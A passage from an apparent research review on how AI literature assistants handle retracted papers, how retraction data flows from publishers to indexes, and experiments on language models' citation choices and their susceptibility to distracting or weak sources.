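In a smaller test in June 2025, MIT Technology Review journalists asked four tools questions based on the 21 retracted medical imaging papers that Gu's team had used with ChatGPT. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA (from the Allen Institute for AI) cited 17, Perplexity cited 11 and Elicit cited five. None of the answers mentioned a retraction.

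Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, told the magazine that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". The company then began combining data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers, down from 18.

The journalists reported no control group of unretracted papers, so they couldn't rule out other changes to the search engine as the cause of the drop from 86% to 24% in two months. But a drop that large is hard to explain by chance, and better data is the most likely cause. The Graz results are also harder to interpret, because Labenbacher's team was collecting answers while Consensus was changing its data.

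### A famous retraction and an obscure one

Two tests that Tay published on 2 and 11 June 2025 help to explain why a tool succeeds or fails. Each turned the title of one retracted paper from 2020 into a question. One was a *Nature Communications* paper on the informal mentorship of young scientists, which had drawn heavy criticism on Retraction Watch, in journal commentaries and on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. The journal retracted the other in June 2021 after a reader spotted an analytical error. That retraction received little attention, with one Retraction Watch post, one PubPeer comment linking to that post, and no mentions in other papers.

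| Tool | Famous retraction | Obscure retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warning | Warning |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warning | Paper not found |
| Undermind | No warning | Warning |
| Scite assistant | No warning | Found only when forced |
| SciSpace | No warning | Found only with filters |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |

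The deep research systems from OpenAI and Google passed both times because they search the open web, where they found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Ai2 ScholarQA seems to have found the famous retraction through later papers that discussed it. No later papers had discussed the obscure one, so ScholarQA summarised that paper without mentioning the retraction.

Undermind, by contrast, flagged the obscure paper but not the famous one. Tay traced this to the titles in its reference lists, where only the obscure paper's title included "RETRACTED". In all these cases, the warning depended on whether the model happened to receive text about the retraction. A check against a retraction database would have worked equally well for both papers.

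Scite's assistant did not retrieve the obscure paper even when Tay let it use 100 publications and restricted the search to the right year and journal. Scite's ordinary search did list the paper and marked it as retracted. Tay had to put the paper in a custom collection and direct the assistant to it. SciSpace also retrieved the paper only after Tay filtered by year and journal.

Tay speculates that some tools rank flagged papers much lower, and that other signals, such as its 40 or more citations in Scite, offset this penalty for the famous paper. Elicit may also not have indexed the obscure paper. If Tay is right, the penalty protects users least from the most cited retracted papers.

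### Uploaded files and stored copies

Users can also skip the search step by uploading a paper. Tay tried this with two copies of a retracted paper, one with no sign of the retraction and one with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. ChatGPT (using OpenAI's o3 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Scite's assistant, Elicit and SciSpace summarised both copies without a warning. Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from files the user supplies, did the same.

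The failure with the clean copy is understandable, although o3 could have searched the web. The failure with the stamped copy is more surprising. Tay thinks text-extraction software often misses the stamp, and found that a tool might notice it only when asked directly whether the paper was retracted. Tay proposes that tools extract the paper's identifier and look it up in a retraction database, whatever the file contains, then warn the user if the paper is listed.

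The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, found similar problems with copies that the tools themselves had stored. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a paper on tamoxifen and breast cancer that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. SciSpace showed no warning and offered what appeared to be the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chat whether the paper had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." A tool that answers this way would fail the last two questions in the Graz test for almost every paper, which may be why SciSpace scored zero.

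Consensus showed no warning, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one in a red banner. Elicit had the stamped PDF and a plain-text version with "RETRACTED" throughout, yet its summary of the paper didn't mention the retraction.

PubMed and the publisher's website both clearly labelled the tamoxifen paper as retracted, but ordinary search services don't always flag retractions. For *Improving the Reliability of Literature Reviews* (2022), Pastor-Ramón, Herrera-Peco and colleagues looked up 50 retracted papers on diabetes in December 2021. PubMed flagged 28 of the 38 it held, Web of Science 18 of 28, Embase 21 of 36 and Scopus 18 of 34. Google Scholar held the most, 48, but flagged only 15. A researcher who switched from Google Scholar to an AI tool in 2025 was therefore not necessarily giving up a safer tool, though nobody has tested both on the same papers and questions.

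### From the journal's notice to the tool

A journal normally publishes a retraction notice as a separate article. The publisher should then update the original paper and report the retraction to Crossref. According to *Retraction Watch*, Crossref's documentation for the retraction database, publishers never reported many of the retractions in the database.

Retraction Watch finds missing retractions by searching publishers' websites, scholarly databases and the web, and by taking reports from readers. It updates its database every working day. Crossref bought the database in September 2023 and offers it free, with a field that shows whether each retraction came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Indexes such as OpenAlex copy this data, and literature tools copy it from the indexes.

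*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) calls the database the most comprehensive public catalogue of retraction notices. But Retraction Watch's cofounder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that a truly comprehensive one would need more resources than anyone has, because every record must be compiled by hand to be accurate.

Sources of retraction data also differ on which papers are retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into one list of 49,924 publications. Only 1,593 of them (3%) were marked as retracted in all four sources. This was mostly because of gaps in coverage, but the sources had conflicting statuses for 10,512 publications (21%). According to *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider,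 2024), these figures describe the sources as of April 2023, before Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database. The purchase did not merge the two sets of records. A later comparison, Tesseract Academy's *Scholarly record ontology*, found that they agreed on 72% of the retracted papers that appeared in either set.

Other errors label papers as retracted when they are not. When OpenAlex started to import Retraction Watch data in December 2023, its yes-or-no retraction field marked about 2,300 works as retracted, although they had received only corrections or expressions of concern (*Retractions data update*, 2024). OpenAlex fixed the records in March 2024, but the errors remain in two downloadable copies of its catalogue from January and February. A tool built on either would repeat the errors until it loaded a newer copy.

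Tesseract Academy also found that OpenAlex systematically flags retraction notices as retracted research. A tool that removes everything with that flag would also remove the notices, which explain why the papers were retracted.

For older retractions, missing flags are a minor problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. When a tool presents such a paper as sound, it is more likely to have ignored the flag, as Scite's assistant did, than to have lacked it. Recent retractions are harder to catch because every copy of the record in the chain can be out of date. In May and June 2026, users of Crossref's forum discussed retractions that a publisher had not added to its Crossref records, and 18 Elsevier articles that may have been marked as retracted by mistake.

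### What NISO asks of publishers and indexes

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends a standard way to pass on this information. Publishers should:

- put "RETRACTED:" before the title, including in the record and in any citation that users can download (the colon avoids confusion with papers on subjects such as "Retracted Teeth");
- stamp the PDF, and add the date of retraction to its first page and running header;
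- make the notice free to read, and link it to the paper in both directions;
- send a machine-readable update to every index that received the original.

Indexes should then promptly update their own record and add the notice. In Tay's tests, the label in the title allowed Undermind to give a warning, while the stamp on the PDF made no difference to any tool. But NISO also wants the retraction recorded in the file's embedded data, where software could read it without interpreting a stamp.

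The recommendations are voluntary and set no deadline for indexes. Following them also won't get every copy marked as retracted, since a publisher may not know which preprint servers or university repositories hold the paper. If a journal has closed and nobody has taken responsibility for it, there may be no one to issue a retraction notice.

Expressions of concern are easier to miss than retractions. Publishers don't usually change the title or stamp the PDF when they issue one, so a tool that relies on the title would present the paper as normal.

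### Excluding retracted papers or showing a warning

The providers of two large databases say their assistants leave out retracted papers. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states that answers from Web of Science Research Assistant exclude them, while ordinary Web of Science searches show them with a flag and the reason for retraction. Filip (2026), in *Informarea cu privire la retractări*, a training presentation for Clarivate's customers, describes the exclusion as automatic.

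Elsevier is more cautious about Scopus AI. Its product page, *Scopus AI*, mentions "extensive steps to try to exclude all retracted articles". Its support page of July 2026, *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*, says that the tool chooses sources by relevance, recency and citation count. The page doesn't mention retractions. Neither company gives an error rate for its filter. Tay's test supports Elsevier's claim, but only for one famous paper. *Scopus release notes 2026* (2026) lists a September upgrade to Scopus AI that no published test covers.

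The best argument for excluding retracted papers is that exclusion needs to work only once, before the model receives any text. A warning has to be passed on at every later step, and in the tests it often wasn't. Scite's answer left out a warning that was in its own record, Elicit's summary left out one that was in its text, and almost every tool that read a stamped PDF failed to report the stamp. The model is unlikely to supply the missing warning from memory. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* checked 145 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used as training data, and for 115 of them found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

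However, a search tool that relies on a database's flags can exclude or warn about only the retracted papers that the database has flagged. Using the flags Pastor-Ramón's team found in 2021, such a tool would have missed 16 of the 34 retracted diabetes papers in Scopus and 10 of the 28 in Web of Science. Both databases may have improved since then, and Web of Science now uses Retraction Watch data.

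When a tool wrongly flags a sound paper as retracted, excluding the paper does more harm than showing a warning, because users can click through from a warning and find no retraction notice, but they never learn that an excluded paper exists. Exclusion would have hidden the 2,300 works that OpenAlex mislabelled.

Excluding retracted papers also keeps the people who most need to know about a retraction from finding out. Someone who has already read the corvanil trial and asks about it by name should learn that the journal withdrew it. If the answer leaves the trial out, they might assume only that it wasn't important enough to mention. Researchers who study misconduct, and reviewers checking whether an old meta-analysis relied on a bad trial, also have good reasons to look for retracted papers and cite them. They are a minority, though, as Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions,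 Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimates that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

Some retracted papers have a corrected version. The Graz sample includes a well-known 2013 paper on a trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 and republished with a new analysis. A good filter would remove the original and keep the republished version, which NISO recommends that search services prioritize.

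Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly, while general assistants should usually show them with their status. Tay recommends excluding them by default, with a marked exception for users who need the paper, and this seems better for any tool that writes summaries. Someone who asks whether a drug works has no use for a withdrawn trial, but does need to hear about it if they name it. The tool can detect this by checking the question for a title or identifier.

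Even a tool that excludes every retracted paper needs a way to show warnings. A paper under an expression of concern may turn out to be sound, so removing it would be premature. A review that relied on a retracted trial may still be right about everything else. The University of Stirling's *New*, an announcement about its library search, describes a flag for articles that cite retracted research, in addition to the existing flag for retracted articles. The new flag is crude because it can't distinguish a review that depends on a retracted trial from one that cites it as a warning, but it shows the reader which references to check.

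## Experiments on which papers language models choose to cite

Even after removing every retracted paper, a literature tool would have far more papers than an answer can cite, and a language model helps choose among them. Several experiments compare models' citation choices with those of human authors. The models mostly cited better-known papers than people did and wrote fewer sentences that disagreed with the work they cited. But most of these models cited from memory, without a search tool, so the results apply less directly to tools that search.

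### Filling the gap left by a human citation

The most detailed experiment is *Citing Less Critically*, from September 2026, in which the researchers removed citations from real papers and had models fill the gaps. They used 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. These contained 63,944 passages with citations, to 132,913 works in all. Each passage went through five steps:

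1. The researchers deleted the citing sentence and kept one sentence on either side.
2. They gave a model this passage, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the deleted sentence had cited.
3. The model named that many papers and wrote a new sentence citing them.
4. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the human sentence and the new one separately as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. The judge did not receive the titles of the cited papers.
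5. The researchers looked up the cited papers in Dimensions, a bibliographic database, for their age, citation counts and authors.

All 1,746 papers appeared after the six models' training data ended, so no model could have copied the missing sentence from memory. The design also compares people and models at the same point in the same argument.

One gap came from a paper about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. The human writer had described studies in which language models failed at a practical form of this ability. GPT-5.1 instead wrote that recent work had shown such abilities emerging in models, and cited a different paper. Its sentence fits the gap but omits the negative finding.

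### Fewer contrasting citations

The judge labeled 21% of the human citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning. All six models wrote fewer contrasting citations. The third column below gives the share of human contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting in the model's version, and the last column gives the share of references that the researchers found in Dimensions.

| Writer | Contrasting | Contrast kept | References found |
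|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | n/a | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 40% |

The models turned 13% to 31% of the contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but only 4% to 8% of the supporting sentences into contrasting ones.

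Guessing could explain part of the shortage of contrasting citations. If the neighbouring sentences don't show what the missing one did, the safest guess is a mention, the most common type. But guessing this way would also reduce supporting citations, and five of the six models wrote more of those than people did (41% for GPT-5.1). GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11% even when it received the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract, in a sample where a third of the human sentences were contrasting.

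However, nobody tested people on the same gaps. A scientist who had not written the paper might also miss many of its criticisms, so the 35% to 51% doesn't show how far the models fall short of a human assistant.

The result also depends on the judge. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also found few contrasting citations from the models, only 5% to 10%. Three people labelled 90 of the human-written sentences, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's on 73% and DeepSeek's on 60%. The majority rejected a third of Gemini's "contrasting" labels, so some of the criticism that the models seemed to drop was probably never in the human-written sentences.

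The same three people labelled GPT-5.1's versions of 77 of these sentences. By majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26% to 18%, a difference of only about six sentences. Gemini's labels showed a drop about twice as large, from 35% to 19%. The supporting share rose by more, from 37% to 55%, which is close to Gemini's figures. The human labels are therefore better evidence that GPT-5.1 adds support than that it removes criticism.

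"Contrasting" is also a broad label, covering both rival methods that a new paper improves on and findings that it disputes. In computing papers, a missing contrasting citation may mean only that the model didn't name a rival method. Medical papers might give quite different results.

### More famous and older papers

The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people chose. The ratio was highest for DeepSeek-V3.2 and was 3.6 for GPT-5.1. This range seems to describe supporting citations, where the gap was widest. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and there Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose papers with fewer citations than the ones people chose. The study's abstract suggests that the preference for popular papers is strongest in contrasting citations, but in its results only the preference for older papers is strongest there.

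The papers people cited for contrast were about two years old on average, and the papers the models chose were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a model without search can't cite a paper that appeared after its training. When the researchers counted only cited works from before 2024, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others. Age probably explains part of the popularity gap, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and the ratios don't adjust for this.

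The popularity figures are also limited to references found in Dimensions. Models can probably name famous papers correctly more often than obscure ones, so excluding the references that were not found could exaggerate the models' preference for famous papers. The researchers repeated the analysis on 12,556 passages where the human authors and all six models each had at least one reference in the database. For supporting citations, four of the models still had ratios of 3.7 to 4.7. This check compares all the models on the same passages, but it still excludes the references that were not found.

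The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 of GPT-5.1's missing titles, and 72 turned out to be real papers, mostly with garbled titles. About a fifth of GPT-5.1's references were therefore real papers absent from the popularity figures. By a rough calculation, even if those papers were cited no more than the papers humans chose, GPT-5.1's ratio would fall only from 3.6 to about 2.7. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are much less reliable, because they rest on 40% of its references and 73 of the 100 missing titles in its sample were fabricated.

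### Reference lists written from memory

In earlier work, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) reported that the references models suggest broadly resemble human ones but favour highly cited papers even more. A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), used papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. Models were given each paper's details and abstract and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reference lists with human ones for 10,000 papers, about 275,000 references in all. As the title indicates, the two kinds of list form similar citation networks but differ in content.

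The largest figures for the popularity of cited papers come from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an early 2026 audit of ten mostly small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompts covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. The models produced 69,557 references, and software confirmed that 40,529 of them were real. The median citation count of the real papers ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano. The audit compares these counts with field medians of 50 to 100, for which it gives no source.

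These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the prompts were for famous work. One prompt was for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the other was for "the most significant recent advances". A human expert given the first prompt would also list papers with far more citations than the median for the field.

It is also unclear whether all 40,529 papers came from memory, because some prompts required the model to select five papers from a supplied list. Models invented 55% of references when asked for influential papers and 74% when asked for recent ones, but only 42% overall. Because the overall rate is lower than both of the others, it must include other prompts, most likely those with lists. If the citation medians also include those prompts, the medians partly reflect which papers the researcher put on the lists.

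The audit also found that 77% to 92% of the real papers were free to read, compared with about 50% to 55% of published literature overall. Models train on text that is available online, which would explain the preference. But free access is a poor guide to quality, because respected journals, predatory journals and unrefereed preprints can all be free to read, and the audit didn't separate them. The 50% to 55% baseline may also be too low, because it is an average for all of science, and one of the audit's four fields, language technology, publishes much of its work as free preprints.

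### Choosing from a supplied list

Assistants that search usually choose from a list, which may show each paper's journal and citation count. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these labels affect the choice. The researchers wrote 250 computer science questions and supplied ten papers for each, with titles, abstracts, venues, citation counts, and the authors' institutions and citation records. Eight models each recommended one paper per question. The researchers then swapped the labels of high-standing and low-standing papers, without changing the titles or abstracts, and asked the models again.

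With the true labels, the high-standing papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52% of the recommendations. With swapped labels, the same papers received 33%, so the labels clearly mattered, at least across the eight models together. In an earlier trial with three small models, venue prestige had the most influence, and citation count had less than half as much.

Newer and larger models were less affected. Swapping the labels changed 22% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 27% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with 63% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes were probably random, because the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. When Jinadu and colleagues gave a middling paper the labels of a famous one, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it slightly less often than chance.

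Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly worked. With the strongest instruction, the share of recommendations that changed after the label swap fell from 44% to 31% across the eight models, while the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 32% to 8%. A user who reads the explanation to learn why a model chose a paper could easily miss the effect of the paper's labels. A milder instruction seemed to make the three newest models slightly more sensitive to the swap.

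Studies differ on whether models favour authors by gender or country. Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, put invented male or female names on lists of real references and had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku select ten from each list. GPT-4o favoured male names when one gender outnumbered the other, while the Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was in the majority. No model showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They found no sign that the models favoured men, white scholars or developed countries. According to an early version, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), the scholars the models named had almost the same gender balance as a list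 of real leading scholars, most of whom were men. The two results are compatible, because a model can match the gender balance of an unequal field and still favour male names when choosing from a list.

The choice of baseline also affects the findings on popularity and age. Tian and colleagues' abstract reports that models prefer highly cited work, but their results show that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the important ones. They had picked the "important" papers partly by citation count, so the recommended papers could hardly have had more. They also discarded recommended papers with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed most of the evidence about obscure work. They found that models preferred recent papers, whereas *Citing Less Critically* found the opposite. A model's choices look new when compared with a list of classics and old when compared with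 the references in a 2025 conference paper.

### The same comparison with search switched on

*Citing Less Critically* includes one test in which GPT-5.1 filled 599 of the gaps using live web search. In that test, 10% of its citations were contrasting, compared with 11% without search and 33% for the human authors in the same sample. Finding more papers evidently didn't make its sentences more critical. The researchers don't report whether search changed the popularity or age of the papers it cited, and no other experiment from 2026 seems to have repeated that comparison.

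A study of a working tool suggests that search might considerably change which papers a language model cites. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) put ten questions about research evaluation to Asta, the successor to Ai2 ScholarQA, in October and November 2025. The median citation count of the papers in Asta's reports ranged from 4 to 62 across the questions. In the first of two rounds, 28 of the 262 references had no citations, and 56 had more than 100.

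That is far below the hundreds of citations in the ten-model audit, but the questions concerned a smaller field and didn't ask for famous papers. The study has no human baseline. One of its tables may also contain a copying error, because it gives the same ten medians for both rounds even though the references changed between them. For one question, only 13 of the original 38 references reappeared.

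*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the papers people opened from Bing and Google, using 246 million arXiv views and downloads from before and after February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing. After the chatbot was added, visitors from Bing began to open papers that were about 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations, relative to visitors from Google. If the chatbot caused the change, it made highly cited work less prominent than Google did. However, the records don't show which visitors used the chatbot, and opening a paper is not the same as citing it. The records also don't cover the deep research systems that came later.

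*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with a language model's help cite more references, on more varied topics, than other recent papers. It warns that some of these references could have little bearing on the argument, though others could usefully link fields.

### What these preferences mean for weak sources

A language model that prefers highly cited papers will seldom choose fringe papers that specialists ignore, because these have few citations. But the same preference could lead it to choose famous findings that later failed or were retracted, because they keep their old citations, which attract more under the cumulative-advantage rule.

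Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the papers on a topic are highly cited. Fringe work makes up 0.5% of the highly cited papers and 3% of the rest. Retracted papers make up 0.3% of the highly cited papers and 0.15% of the rest. A tool takes 80% of its citations from the highly cited papers.

| Weak source | Share of the literature | Share of the tool's citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
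| Fringe work | 2.75% | 1.0% | 0.36 |
| Retracted papers | 0.165% | 0.27% | 1.6 |

The same preference filters out fringe work and increases citations to retracted papers. The increase occurs only if retractions are more common among highly cited papers. Mohasel Arjomandi's citation counts from before retraction suggest that they are, but the real difference may be smaller than in this example.

Nobody seems to have tested either effect directly. *Citing Less Critically* and the ten-model audit measured how popular the chosen papers were, but not whether they were retracted, refuted or fringe. The tests with famous retracted papers show that assistants can cite them without a warning, but not that fame made this more likely.

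The first step of the argument about criticism has stronger support. Readers often learn that a claim is disputed from a sentence that cites evidence against it, and GPT-5.1 wrote fewer contrasting sentences even with search. But the experiments don't show whether the missing sentences concerned serious disputes, or whether readers of the models' versions became more confident in a doubtful claim. Human authors also neglect critical evidence, as Greenberg's muscle-disease network shows.

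The effect on retracted papers would be fairly easy to measure. The data from the ten-model audit are public, so researchers could check its 40,529 real references against the Retraction Watch database. If the models cited retracted papers at the 0.2% rate found in the recent literature, about 80 of those references would be to retracted papers, enough to detect a doubling of that rate even though many of the references are repeats. For assistants that search, researchers could adapt the label-swapping test by marking the same paper as retracted in one list and not in another. They could then measure how much the label affects the choice by comparing how often a model recommends the paper from each list.

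## Experiments on how weak or irrelevant sources change a model's conclusions

A citation to a weak or irrelevant paper does the most harm when the paper changes the model's answer. To measure that harm, researchers usually give a model its sources directly, without a search step, and alter one of them.

### Off-topic passages and near misses

In the basic experiment on irrelevant text, researchers give a model questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, then add passages that don't contain it and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on document understanding, Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant material easily distracts language models, but Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2024 that some off-topic documents can help.

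*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) scored each irrelevant passage by showing a model the question and the passage, and telling it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer.

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines

Amiraz and colleagues scored each distracting passage by how likely a model was to answer from it rather than decline, so a passage scores 0.1 if the model would decline nine times in ten. They called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones, and placed one or the other beside the passage with the answer. With only the right passage, seven open models answered 79% to 84% of factual questions correctly. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the smallest drop with a hard distractor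 but still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A hard distractor, written by another model for the test, described the belief that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage hardly distracted Llama 3.3 70B, which had a score of 0.04. Scientific refutations must also state a claim in order to reject it.

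Better search doesn't stop irrelevant passages from distracting a model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and that reranking made the top ones even more distracting. A good reranker lets fewer irrelevant passages through, but the ones that remain look most like an answer.

### Why a near miss does more harm than random text

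A near miss often contains something of the right type, such as a film title or an effect size, that a model can mistake for the answer. In the corvanil example, a near miss might be a trial of the drug for cluster headache, which reports an effect but doesn't answer a question about migraine. An irrelevant passage, such as one about bridge design, contains nothing the model could mistake for the answer.

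The way language models process text adds to the effect. A model scores each part of its input and converts the scores into shares of attention, which determine how much each part affects the next word.

attention on the right passage = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all passages

Suppose the right passage scores 9, an on-topic passage without the answer scores 8, and an unrelated passage scores 1. Among 100 unrelated passages, the right one gets 97% of the attention. Replacing 10 of the unrelated passages with on-topic ones causes most of the loss, cutting that share to 21%, and replacing all 100 cuts it to 3%.

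Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found a similar pattern in accuracy. They filled a long input with roughly a thousand short passages and varied the share that were on topic. In one set-up with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of on-topic distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy. The figure would have been 10% if every distractor had done equal harm.

In a filtering test, removing on-topic distractors helped little more than removing the same amount of random text, so most of the gain came from shortening the input. A clear advantage appeared only when the on-topic share was close to zero. The test included no shares between 44% and 3%, so it doesn't show where the advantage begins.

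Nearly all the papers a literature tool finds are on topic, so by this account discarding the few irrelevant ones would help mainly by shortening the input. This may not hold in practice, because tools usually give the model 5 to 50 papers rather than a thousand passages, and the filtering test used only two small models.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, giving them either a random document or a look-alike passage that a language model had written from the question. The table shows their results averaged over three sets of questions that require retrieved information.

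| Correct answers | No added text | Random document | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 77% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 68% | 45% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 74% | 67% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 54% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 58% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% | 49% | 18% |

Look-alikes did more harm than random documents in every model except DeepSeek-R1. They also did far more harm than the distractors in the earlier test, probably because a passage written to resemble an answer is more misleading than most passages in a real collection. The effect also varied by question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 33% on one set but only from 66% to 64% on another.

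The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a performance drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for an 8-billion-parameter model and comes from a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The mean covers 11 tests, some of them unrelated to retrieval. The result for agents may matter more to users of deep research systems. When Lee and colleagues let models plan in steps and use tools, accuracy rose with clean inputs, but with distractors it fell below that of the same models without planning or tools. A mistaken idea from one step could carry over into the next.

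Planted data can do even more damage. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single misleading document cut the accuracy of four research agents by 66 to 88 percentage points.

### The same claim from different sources

To test whether models discount weak sources, researchers need to keep the claim fixed and change only who makes it or what evidence supports it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study, used real web paragraphs on 238 disputed questions. Real pages differ in wording as well as quality, so later experiments control more of the text. For example, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses equally plausible conflicting facts to isolate the effect of the source. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varies the authority behind 12 health claims, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and separately varies the quality of the evidence.

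In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models adopted the same wrong answer far more often when it was attributed to an apparently credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's own belief. The outside sources included an expert, a reference work and several independent sources that agreed. A literature tool attributes nearly every claim to a published source, and papers that repeat one study can look like independent agreement, so a model may count the same evidence more than once.

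Trusting a reputable source is reasonable if nothing else is known about the claim. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested what happens when the evidence itself shows that something is wrong. They gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate, and asked for a single estimate. One source's message varied. It could be a bare claim, describe a plausible method, or add statistics that were either valid or impossible. Reliance on that source was measured as follows:

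reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's claim − average of the other sources)

A reliance score of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the source's number. In one conversation, an analyst claimed that retention was 49%, with a confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Pradhan and Goley give a sample size of 2,400 customers for such an interval, but a survey of that size would produce one about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%, a reliance score of 0.82 to 0.91.

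Across the three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, while GPT-5.4's averaged 0.48 and 0.58. Yet both models identified the impossible retention interval every time when given only the claim and told to review the statistics. However, GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in only 20% of the tests on disease prevalence, and all six models also criticised every valid claim.

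The models were somewhat critical of their sources. Technical jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing to a source's influence. When asked which source was most credible, Opus chose the one with impossible statistics 84% of the time, compared with 99% when the statistics were valid and 97% when there were none. Opus therefore discounted the impossible statistics somewhat when ranking sources, but hardly at all when making estimates.

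These sources were chat messages, and only one of the three subjects was medical. A research paper gives a model more text to check than a chat message, but it also looks more authoritative. New evidence against a claim may also have too little effect. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence in an answer, but the drop was not statistically significant.

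### Comparison with systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and draw an overall conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 284 findings from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit known for such reviews. The models received abstracts, or full texts where these were openly licensed, and had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

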